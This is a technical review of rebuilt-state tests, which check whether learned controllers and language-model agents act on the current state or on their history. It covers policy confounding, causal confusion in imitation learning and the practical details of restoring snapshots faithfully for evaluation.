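# Does a learned controller follow the state or the history? Rebuilt-state tests across problem sizes and domains

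## What the test asks: state, history and two ways to fail

A learned controller is a rule for choosing the next action from the information it receives, learned through training rather than written by a programmer. Today it is usually a neural network. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, call it a policy. Learned controllers steer robots, play video games and, as language-model agents, edit software. A controller that does well may be responding to the current situation. But if that situation nearly always arises in the same way, the path that led there may be enough to pick the right action. A controller can then ignore most of the current situation and still score just as well on ordinary runs.

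Evaluators try to tell these cases apart by setting up a situation directly, without the steps that normally produce it, and letting the controller continue from there. They can repeat the test on larger problems and other kinds of task. The literature has no standard name for this method. Papers use the terms relay evaluation, out-of-trajectory evaluation, residual starts and blind continuation, and "rebuilt-state test" describes them all. For example, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent the original request and the files that an earlier agent left behind, but no record of what the earlier agent did.

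### State, observation and history

In a rebuilt-state test, the state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next and what it is worth. An observation is what the controller receives at a given moment, and it may show the state in full or only in part. Writers use the word "state" loosely, and the web page *State variables* points out that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning never quite defines it. The book first describes the state as the information available about the environment. Later it requires the state to include everything about past interaction that matters for the future, which is the stricter meaning the test needs. A camera image fits the first description but may not meet the later requirement, because it can leave out a great deal that matters.

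A moving object makes the gap concrete. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, describes a robot approaching a docking station. Its state is its position $p$ relative to the station together with its velocity $v$, and the controller chooses an acceleration $a$. With a time step $h$, and leaving out the random noise in Lee's version,

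$$p_{t+1} = p_t + h v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + h a_t.$$

Suppose two such robots are each one metre from the station, the first drifting away at half a metre per second and the second approaching at the same speed. They have the same position now, but a tenth of a second later the first is at 1.05 metres and the second at 0.95. This happens whatever their controllers command, because acceleration changes velocity first and position only afterwards. The first robot has to turn round and the second will soon have to brake, so no rule that uses position alone can be right for both.

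Once the description includes velocity, though, earlier positions add nothing. That is the Markov property: a description of the present is Markov if it makes the history unnecessary for predicting what follows. Writing $S$ for the state, $A$ for the action, $R$ for the reward and $H_t$ for everything up to and including the present state, Lee states it as

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

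The Markov property belongs to a description of the world. For example, the same robot has a Markov description (position and velocity) and a non-Markov one (position alone).

When the current observation leaves out part of the state, the controller can often recover it from the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) describes two remedies. One network receives the last ten frames at once, while the other receives one frame at a time but is recurrent, so it carries hidden values forward from step to step. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the opposite example, a version of CartPole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller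 receives only velocities and has to add them up over time to recover the rest of the state.

A controller's internal memory is what it carries from step to step. In a recurrent network, this memory is the hidden state, which *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes as a summary of past interaction that the network keeps updating. In a language-model agent, it is the text in the model's context.

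So using history is not in itself a fault. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, states formally that two histories can end in the same camera view and the same readings of the robot's own body even though an expert would act differently after each. For example, a robot that has to press a button twice may see the same scene before and after the first press. History can also reveal a hidden condition that changes how the world responds. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a paper on racing unfamiliar vehicles, gives this reason for using a history-based policy, which it defines as one that takes the current observation plus a fixed number of recent observation–action pairs.

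A controller is history-dependent when it acts differently in the same state after a change to its history or its memory. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which two different opening moves both put an agent in "lane zero". After one move, the controller picks among its three next actions with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6; after the other, with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An observer who sees only the lane cannot predict these probabilities correctly in both cases, but one who also sees the controller's memory can. Such dependence need not reduce performance, since two actions may be equally good. But if the description of the state is complete, nothing in the past can make one action better than another, so any dependence that lowers performance is a defect.

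### Size and domain

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) is a paper in generalised planning, which looks for one policy that solves many problems from the same domain. A domain roughly fixes the kinds of object and what the actions do, while a problem fixes the number of objects, where they start and the goal. For example, stacking five blocks and stacking fifty are two sizes in one domain, and driving a lorry is another domain. If a controller is used without retraining, applying it to problems larger than those it trained on is called size transfer, and applying it to a different kind of task is called domain transfer.

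Size can mean distance as well as number. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put the children's game of hot and cold on an infinite grid. The agent never sees its position, only whether its last move took it nearer to the goal or farther away. Training runs start within three steps of the goal and test runs start $n$ steps away, with the rules and rewards unchanged. An agent that uses its recent history to work out which of eight directions to travel in can play at any distance, because that rule does not depend on position. The paper contributes a theoretical bound rather than a trained agent, but its example illustrates how testing on larger problems can show whether a learned rule depends on the size of the training problem.

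### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training without being what makes the answer right. The best-known account of the idea is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore sort the pictures correctly: look at the shape, count the white pixels, or check the location. All three also score well on new pictures from the same source, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

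Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also work on fresh data of the same kind, and only some of those still work when the data change systematically. Shortcuts are the rules that work on fresh data of the same kind but fail after a systematic change. Nothing in the training data marks them as wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as the intended one depends partly on who is judging. People, for example, expect a star to be identified by its shape.

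The same paper lists three requirements for a good test: a clear shift away from the training data, a well-defined right answer, and difficulty for most current models. Difficulty is a sensible requirement when choosing a benchmark, but it matters much less when diagnosing a particular controller, since a pass is informative too. A well-defined right answer is essential. If an evaluator rebuilds a situation and leaves out something the controller needs to know, no controller could do well, and a failure shows nothing about the controller.

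### Rebuilding and replaying

An evaluator can bring a controller to a chosen state in two ways. In a history replay, the evaluator feeds the controller the recorded steps that led to the state, so its memory ends up as it would have if it had taken those steps itself. In a rebuilt-state test, the evaluator sets up the state directly, and the controller starts without that history.

An evaluator may replay earlier steps to the environment without showing them to the controller, so the word "replay" can mislead. The state counts as rebuilt if the controller doesn't see those steps. Li and colleagues apply a saved patch for tasks in a code repository. For tasks that involve a whole machine, they rerun the earlier agent's recorded terminal commands on a fresh copy and save the result. The agent under test sees none of those commands, so this still counts as a rebuilt state.

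### Three controllers in a corridor

Picture a corridor of $n$ cells, numbered from 0 to $n-1$. The controller has to move right to the last cell and then up, in the fewest moves possible. A move into a wall leaves it where it is and still counts. The state is the cell number together with the length of the corridor, and the controller can observe both the cell number and the distance to the end. Three controllers have trained, always from cell 0 and always with $n = 5$:

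- A reads the distance to the end. It goes right while the distance is above zero and up when it is zero.
- B counts its own moves. It goes right four times, then up.
- C reads the cell number. It goes right below cell 4, and up at cell 4 or beyond.

| Test | Moves allowed | A (distance) | B (count) | C (cell number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start at cell 0, n = 5 | 5 | pass | pass | pass |
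| Replay to cell 3, n = 5 | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Direct placement at cell 3, memory empty, n = 5 | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| Ordinary start at cell 0, n = 9 | 9 | pass | fail | fail |
| Direct placement at cell 4, memory empty, n = 9 | 5 | pass | pass, by coincidence | fail |

After the replay, B's count is three, so it goes right once more and then up. After direct placement in the same cell, its count is zero, so it goes right once, reaches the end, pushes into the wall three times and then goes up. That takes five moves when two are enough. B's next move from cell 3 is the same in both conditions, so an evaluator who compared only that move would see no difference. B would also pass if the limit were five moves instead of two.

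In the longer corridor, B and C both walk from the ordinary start to cell 4 and turn up into the wall, but for different reasons. When they start at cell 4 with empty memories, C turns up at once, while B takes four steps to the right, which happens to be exactly the remaining distance.

B and C both owe their success to the path they trained on. B is history-dependent, because its behaviour changes when its memory is changed and the state is kept the same. C has no memory. *Same World, Differently Given* (2026) recalls an old distinction between reactive agents, which respond only to the current input, and dynamical ones, whose past shapes their response through an internal state. C is purely reactive, but it still fails because it reads the wrong part of the state. In a five-cell corridor, "cell 4" and "the end" are the same place, so training there could not have taught C to tell them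 apart. Both controllers use a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, with B's cue in its memory and C's in the state.

Both cases also occur outside corridors. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a grid world that matches each one. In "Watch the Time" the agent can see its location and a clock. It always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, so the clock alone is enough to choose the right action, as B's count is. In "Diversion" the agent observes its row and column, and nothing is hidden. An agent that has settled on a path along the top row can ignore the row, and this causes mistakes only when a diversion forces it down to the bottom row. This is the same kind of mistake as C's, but without any change of size. The paper attributes both cases to policy confounding, in which the agent's own settled behaviour creates the misleading correlation.

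Testing one rebuilt state at one size cannot distinguish these controllers. B fails and C passes when placed at cell 3 of the short corridor, but the results reverse at cell 4 of the long one. Testing every cell at $n = 5$ still does not separate A from C, because both pass from all five. At $n = 9$, A passes from all nine cells, B only from cell 4 and C only from cell 8, so B and C have the same score and differ only in which cell they pass from. An evaluator also needs controls to check that B fails because it lacks its history, not because an empty memory in mid-corridor is itself an unusual condition.

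Together, the two placements distinguish A, B and C. They would not reveal the flaw in a fourth controller that turns upward at cell 4 in a five-cell corridor and at cell 8 in any other. That controller passes every row of the table, but in a seven-cell corridor it moves into the end wall and stays there.

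## How training lets the path stand in for the state

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by trying actions more or less at random, so early in training it reaches the same place by many routes. As it learns which routes earn reward, it repeats those and drops the others. Its training data then cover only a small part of the environment, where two variables can be correlated even though they are unrelated elsewhere. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. A network that relies on such a correlation can make mistakes when something forces the agent off its usual route.

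### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal to reach. Reaching the matching goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input includes past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

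An agent that wanders about needs the signal all the way. Now suppose it has settled on two routes, going up and along the top after a green signal, and down and along the bottom after a purple one. From its first move onwards, its location gives the signal away: an agent in the top row must have seen green. It can ignore the signal from then on and still reach the right goal by a shortest path every time. (The maze has other shortest paths, and the habit works only if the two chosen ones do not overlap.)

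For the test, the experimenters put ice in the middle of the maze, which slides the agent from the upper cell to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that uses the signal can still pick the right goal, but one that uses only its location is now in the wrong row and heads for the wrong goal. The ice changes the rules of the maze, but the paths it produces were all possible without it. The agent also keeps its history, so an empty memory cannot explain a failure.

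### What a settled policy makes unnecessary

Suau and colleagues describe a state $s$ as a list of variables. (When the current observation is incomplete, the list holds the whole history of observations and actions.) A representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the variables and drops the rest, so states that differ only in the dropped variables look the same. $\Phi$ is Markov if, for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

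$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s''\in\{s'\}^{\Phi}} T(s''\mid s,a)=\Pr(\Phi(s')\mid\Phi(s),a).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $T(s''\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s''$, and $\{s'\}^{\Phi}$ is the set of states that look like $s'$. The condition means that the variables $\Phi$ keeps are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, whichever look-alike state the agent is in. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any more variables would stop it being Markov. In the maze, the minimal representation is $\langle x_0, l_t\rangle$, the initial signal and the current location.

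To be $\pi$-Markov, or Markov under the policy $\pi$, a representation only has to meet the same two conditions in the states $\mathcal{S}^\pi$ that $\pi$ visits and for the actions that $\pi$ takes there. It is $\pi$-minimal if dropping any of its variables would break these weaker conditions. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, the $\pi$-minimal representation from the first move onwards is $l_t$ alone.

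Proposition 1 in the paper generalizes this. For any policy $\pi$ and any minimal representation $\Phi^*$, there is a $\pi$-Markov representation that needs no variables beyond those in $\Phi^*$, and sometimes needs fewer. It needs no others because $\Phi^*$ meets the conditions in every state, including those $\pi$ visits. It can need fewer because a policy that never takes some action never reaches the states that only that action leads to, so a variable used only to distinguish those states from the visited ones is no longer needed. For example, an agent that never moves needs no variables at all. The maze is more worrying because the policy there is optimal, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to keep track of the signal.

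To say when such a saving is a mistake, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from causal inference, which stands for setting a variable by hand rather than observing it. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the predicted next state. The left side covers only the look-alike states that the policy visits, and the right side covers all of them. Under the settled policy, arriving at the green goal always brings +1. If someone sets the location by hand, it brings +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A rebuilt-state test carries out this operation literally when it places an agent beside the green goal after a purple signal.

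Theorem 1 shows that any $\pi$-Markov representation that uses only part of a minimal representation is confounded. If it were not, its predictions would also hold in the unvisited look-alike states, and it would be fully Markov. That is impossible for anything smaller than a minimal representation. Proposition 2 shows that a $\pi$-minimal representation can also contain variables that no minimal representation needs, such as a clock.

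### What the agents did

The propositions show that an agent can drop a variable without loss, but they don't show that it will. To test whether it does, Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from runs of its current policy. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a buffer of stored experience, much of which comes from older policies. They averaged each result over ten training runs and reported the returns as curves rather than numbers.

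PPO's return rises at first in both the ordinary maze and the icy one. Once the agent settles on its preferred routes, its return on ice starts to fall. DQN performs optimally in both mazes, even long after its policy has settled, which shows that the networks receive enough information to solve the icy maze.

A further check suggests that the PPO network learned to use the signal late in the route and then forgot, rather than never learning to. The experimenters swapped the green signal for a purple one in the network's input, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a large effect in the top right cell, which comes late in the route. After 100,000 steps, it had no effect there, but its effect in the starting cell had grown.

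The same pattern appears in two other grid worlds, Diversion and Key2Door. In Diversion, the agent stops using its row. In Key2Door, the agent sees only its location and has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Training always starts near the key, so during training an agent close to the door always has the key. The test is a small rebuilt-state test that starts the agent in the second-to-last cell without the key. PPO does badly here as well, but DQN does not.

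The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all widen the range of paths in the training data. DQN coped with the ice when its buffer held the last 100,000 experiences, but got worse as training went on when it held only the last 10,000. Making the small-buffer agent take a random action 10% of the time, even late in training, restored its performance. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze and helped in Diversion, but was not enough in Key2Door.

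These toy environments were built to show the problem, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic ones. However, they interpret some earlier findings as examples of it, including memorised action sequences in Atari games and trained agents that fail when they start from unfamiliar states.

### The advantage function

PPO's failures depend on a detail of how it updates the policy. Algorithms like PPO run the current policy, then change the probability of each action they tried in proportion to a score. The score can be the Q-value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. More often it is the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the policy's average total future reward from that state. Engineers prefer the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that using the advantage also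 weakens habits of this kind.

The argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose the network's representation merges several states. Its estimate of $V$ then has to average over every state–action pair that looks the same. Let $p$ be the share of those cases taken up by one particular pair, and let $\tilde Q$ be the average Q-value of the others. Then $V=pQ+(1-p)\tilde Q$, and subtracting this from $Q$ gives

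$$A_\Phi(s,a)=(1-p)\,(Q-\tilde Q).$$

A very common pair has $p$ close to 1, so its score shrinks towards zero, while a rare pair keeps nearly its full score. For this to work, $Q$ must come at least partly from the rewards the agent collected. If a network that merges the same states also estimates $Q$, the result no longer holds in this form.

Suau calculates the scores for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it holds the key. The table gives the scores for moving right into the door from the neighbouring cell, for a network that uses only location. The policies differ in how often they choose the best action.

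| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having no key beside the door | Q-value, with key | Advantage, with key | Q-value, no key | Advantage, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.168 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful trip adds a full-strength push towards "go right in this cell", and going right without the key adds no push against it. With advantages, the push from a routine success shrinks as the policy improves, and the rare mistake gets a strong negative score. But by then the agent is almost never beside the door without the key, so that negative score hardly ever enters the training data. Much of the protection probably comes from the shrinking push, because routine successes then barely change the network and so overwrite little of what it had learned about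 the key. Even a fairly noisy policy seldom gets to the door without the key, which may also explain why random actions did not fix the problem for PPO in the original Key2Door.

The effect exists only because training uses limited samples, since the two scores would give the same update with the exact gradient. Consistent with this, larger batches improved the agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, though they made little difference in the T-Maze.

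Suau trained PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, on advantages and on Q-values in all three grid worlds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and altered versions, but those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This seems inconsistent with the earlier experiments, where PPO failed although it uses advantages by default. Suau suggests that it failed because most PPO software normalises the advantages in each batch, which removes the scaling that the argument relies on. When he tested this, agents failed the altered Key2Door only when normalisation was on.

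In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one fixed route for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept varying theirs. Varying the route protects against policy confounding on its own, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from the reweighting and how much from the variety. Suau makes no claim about larger environments and notes that using advantages does not guarantee a representation based on the true causes.

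### Imitators that copy the previous action

In imitation learning, an expert supplies the narrow set of paths. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from recorded observations. Researchers noticed years ago that giving such a network more information could make it drive or walk worse.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but on the road the light comes on only after the network itself has braked. With the dashboard masked, an identical network has to look at the road.

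They reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out expert actions better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played. They also reported a result from Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out data than a network without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99), but it drove about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions.

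Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such cases to one cue, the expert's previous action. When a driver waits at a red light and pulls away on green, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts every recorded action except pulling away, but a stopped car that follows this rule never moves. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can infer the previous action from its recent observations.

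The researchers trained imitators to control six simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid, using the last two observations. A separate network then tried to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the humanoid, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators whose actions were more predictable also tended to get lower rewards, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run, which suggests that the greater predictability wasn't just a result of smoother movement.

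Both groups tried to remove the shortcut while keeping the useful information. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of the input variables. They then chose a subset by asking the expert about states where the candidate subsets led to different actions, or by running the network with each candidate and comparing the rewards. Wen and colleagues trained the imitator's internal features to hide the previous action from a second network, which also received the correct next action. The imitator therefore gained nothing by hiding information that the two actions shared. Wen and colleagues point out that when successive actions are similar, removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of what predicts the next one.

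### Demonstrators who act on more than the present

Robotics research in 2026 has found a different reason to be careful about removing history, namely that human demonstrators do not act on the current state alone. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call an expert Markovian if its choice depends only on the current observation, $\pi_E(a_t\mid o_{\le t})=\pi_E(a_t\mid o_t)$, and non-Markovian otherwise. A person may pause for a moment, follow a plan made several seconds earlier, or be slow to notice that a step is finished. According to *Chronos*, an imitator can copy such a person successfully only if its input contains everything in the history that bears on the expert's decision.

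Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested which observation best predicts a person's action at a given moment. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier was the best predictor, and every observation less than 18 steps old predicted the action better than the current one. If people acted only on the present, an old observation could not carry more information about their action than the current one.

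In action chunking, a common practice in robotics, a network predicts a series of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives another. Lazzati and colleagues found that a network given an old observation at every step does at least as well as chunking on these tasks. Chunking thus seems to help partly because it makes the robot act on old information, as the human demonstrators did.

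Zeng and colleagues wrote two scripted experts for a simulated furniture task in which a robot screws a leg into a table top. The first used only the current and previous states. The second added hidden plans, waits of up to 16 steps and repeated attempts to line up the leg. The imitators saw two frames at a time. Those trained on the first script did best when they took a new observation after every action, while those trained on the second script or on human demonstrations did best when they carried out several actions between observations. When this second group took observations too often, they hovered over the leg or kept lining it up without picking it up. Two frames cannot show how long a pause has lasted, so an imitator that has learned to pause may never start moving again.

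Giving the imitator a longer history reduced the problem. With 1,000 demonstrations from the modified script, networks that received 12 to 20 frames and took a new observation after fewer than four actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, against 90.6% for the best two-frame network. The difference was larger on a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. With a new observation after every two actions, the robot's success rate rose from 50% with two frames to 90% with eight, then fell to 75% with twelve. Each of these rates comes from only 20 trials, so the drop at twelve frames could be chance, though Zeng and colleagues saw similar drops in other experiments.

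In the T-Maze, the signal is part of the state because it determines which goal is rewarded. The history in these experiments instead reveals a demonstrator's private plan, such as approaching the table leg from the left. That plan doesn't affect how the leg behaves or the reward for finishing the table. An imitator needs the history to continue the plan, but a controller trained on the task itself might not. If an imitator fails after an evaluator removes its history, the failure may show only that it can no longer recover the plan it was copying.

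A longer history does not always help either. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators that had human-like motion. They generated fresh demonstrations throughout training so that the networks could not overfit. Imitators that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while those that carried out 25 actions at a time did well. When the script made a new plan at every step, which removes the dependence on the past, the gap narrowed but did not close. Adding the previous 24 states to the input improved the fit to the demonstrations but could make performance worse.

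This is the pattern that de Haan and colleagues described, here with effectively unlimited data. It seems to conflict with the gains that Zeng and colleagues report from longer histories. However, the two groups used different tasks, and Zeng and colleagues worked from camera images while Park and Levine mostly used numerical states, so the comparison can't show why the results differ. Park and Levine offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The imitator may be copying its previous action, or a longer input may be more likely to contain something unfamiliar. If the imitator is copying, changing the recorded past should alter its next action even when both versions of the past are familiar from training. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the errors should be concentrated where the history is unlike anything in the demonstrations.

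## How a state is rebuilt, and what the comparison must control

Rebuilt-state tests face the same kind of ambiguity as Park and Levine's experiments, because rebuilding a state can change several things at once. It removes the history, but it may also accidentally alter the environment or put the controller in a situation it never encountered in training. If the controller then does worse, any of these changes could be the reason. Evaluators need extra control conditions to separate them, and must plan these early because the necessary records often can't be recovered later.

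### The procedure

In a rebuilt-state test, the evaluator chooses a state, records what defines it, rebuilds it, checks the copy, clears or sets the controller's memory, runs the controller and scores the result.

The choice of state shouldn't depend on what the controller does next. If an evaluator takes states only from successful runs, the controller's original score is 100%, and the rebuilt version cannot score higher. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how language-model agents recover from mistakes, avoids this by selecting states with a fixed procedure that ignores later outcomes. Its agents receive the recorded history as well as the restored environment, so it is not a rebuilt-state test, but most of the practical problems are the same.

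For the recording step, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes environment state from process state. Environment state includes files and database entries. Process state is what the running programs hold, such as open files and the current position in a stream of random numbers. Both are separate from the history the agent can see.

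Evaluators often fail to keep enough of this information. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct past results from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a large public collection of tests for AI systems. For 110 of them, they could not find all the evidence they needed, such as the original observations or a judge model's decisions. Rerunning an evaluation produces new evidence instead of recovering the old. They add that reconstructing some results may require a restorable copy of the environment.

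The limit on moves also has to be set for each state, since a controller that starts near the goal needs fewer moves to reach it. A limit that is too high can hide a failure, as it would for the move-counting controller in the corridor.

### Three ways to set up a state

In a simulator, the evaluator can often set the state variables directly. Placing a controller at cell 3 of the corridor means setting one number. This leaves little history behind only if the evaluator knows about every variable. A simulator may also store a velocity, the previous action, a random seed or a step counter that ends the run after a fixed time. If some of these keep their old values, the controller starts in a mixture of two states. The evaluator can also create a state that no sequence of actions could produce, such as a robot arm inside a table.

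Some variables are hard to classify as state or history, such as the clock in Suau and colleagues' "Watch the Time". If a task has a deadline, the clock is part of the state and the evaluator must set it correctly. Otherwise, the clock only reflects the history, and the evaluator can set it to several values to see whether the agent relies on it.

A software agent's environment has too many variables to write by hand, so evaluators usually save a copy of the machine, called a snapshot, and restore it later. The copy has to include everything the task depends on. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on sandboxes (isolated machines in which agents run code), explains that restoring only the files can leave a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while a program restored without its files may resume with files that have changed since the snapshot.

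One approach is to save more state. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves local and remote state together, between two of the agent's actions. Another approach is to restrict what the agent may leave running. The system in *TenonAgent* (2026) rebuilds a sandbox from its files, but only if each action runs as a fresh process that has finished, later actions need only files in designated folders, and the record of the agent's progress and conversation is outside the sandbox. If the task needs a background server, the system keeps the original sandbox running instead of attempting a rebuild.

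A full snapshot keeps more history than a rebuilt-state test needs. It can contain logs, timestamps, step counters and background programs, whether or not they matter to the task.

The remaining method is to replay the recorded actions in a fresh environment and then discard the record. The environment updates its own variables, so the evaluator does not need a complete list of them. But the result may differ between replays. Dokme and colleagues give the example of a command that depends on the network. Replay also recreates the logs and background programs that the original actions produced. The evaluator has to keep the controller under test out of the replay or reset its memory afterwards.

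Some traces of the past are part of the state, so a rebuild should not delete them all. A half-finished program shows what an earlier agent did, but it also determines what the next agent has to do. A log of old commands usually doesn't affect the task, though an agent that reads it can learn how the state came about. The states that Li and colleagues rebuild can contain both kinds of evidence, including the earlier agent's notes and command history. To test whether such a log matters, an evaluator can delete it from half of the copies and compare the results.

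### Checking the copy

Evaluators commonly check a restored state by computing its fingerprint, or hash, and comparing it with the one they computed when saving the state. A fingerprint is a short string computed from data so that almost any change to the data gives a different string.

Some differences are harmless, so an exact comparison can reject a good copy. When the system in *EvoUndo* (2026) compares states, it puts dictionary entries in a standard order, replaces temporary identifiers with placeholders and ignores timestamps. Whether each of these choices is appropriate depends on the task. For example, timestamps matter if an agent has to find the newest file.

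Several systems reject copies that fail such checks. Dokme and colleagues compare recorded tool outputs, database values and fingerprints before they let the model act. The Accio Team (2026) describes a similar rule for agent training in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*. Its system may restore a snapshot, replay actions from a fixed starting environment or reconnect to a saved session. It accepts the result only if the fingerprints match and the grader's required conditions hold.

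Matching fingerprints can still give false confidence, as an experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows. They took snapshots of 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment where they could make tool calls fail at random. A fixed script replaced the agent, so model variability could not affect the results. They restored each snapshot into a process with the same random seed as the original run and compared what happened next.

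The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% failure rate, and in 20 at a 20% failure rate. Yet five copies of each state always agreed with one another. The snapshots did not record how far the original run had got through its random numbers. If it had used 30, the original would continue with the 31st, but every copy would start again from the first, so comparing copies with each other couldn't reveal the error.

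When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the random stream, all the differences disappeared. Replaying the recorded actions with the original seed also worked in all 24 states, because the replay used up the same random numbers. A comparison with the original run revealed the fault, and an evaluator could use a separately replayed run for the same purpose.

The fault never changed the final grade because the script kept retrying failed calls, so an evaluator who looked only at final grades would have missed it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the fault would change a model's behaviour.

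An evaluator who runs each condition often enough can compare success rates without matching every random event, as long as the events have the same probabilities in each condition. Exact repetition may be impossible anyway when the model runs on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched.

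In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) study agents that use a computer through its screen. They check a state by its behaviour instead, counting two states as equivalent if the same later actions lead to the same results from both. This can detect a change to a settings file that a screenshot does not show. They first replay each recorded sequence of actions several times and keep it only if it succeeds every time. A recovered state passes if the remaining actions still complete the task and the screen also looks right.

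This check covers only one recorded sequence of actions, so it can miss a difference in a file that the sequence never opens but another controller would. The check also relies on the final outcome, which did not reveal the random-number fault. Fingerprints and behavioural checks catch different errors, so it makes sense to use both.

### When restoration fails

An evaluator who restores only part of an intermediate state could easily conclude that agents cannot continue from it, when the failure comes from the missing part. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a repair task in which part of the progress was in a database outside the code repository. They saved the machine partway through and started new agents from the full snapshot, from only the saved code changes, or from scratch. Agents with the full snapshot finished the task in four of five runs. Agents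 with only the code changes finished none of five, the same as agents that started from scratch.

In the one failure from a full snapshot, the agent had the database but mistakenly started the server without applying a remaining database update. The numbers are small and come from a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the experiment used. Still, the failures from the copy made from the code changes are to be expected, because that copy lacked a database the grader required.

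Restoring a state can also fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the software kept using the databases already in memory. They found the problem only by comparing the fingerprint of the restored data with that of the original.

Li and colleagues lost 9 of 207 candidate states while rebuilding and validating them. Discarding such states is sensible, but it can make the sample less representative, because states with network connections or background programs are probably harder to rebuild and may drop out more often. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator should also remove each discarded state from the condition in which the controller keeps its history.

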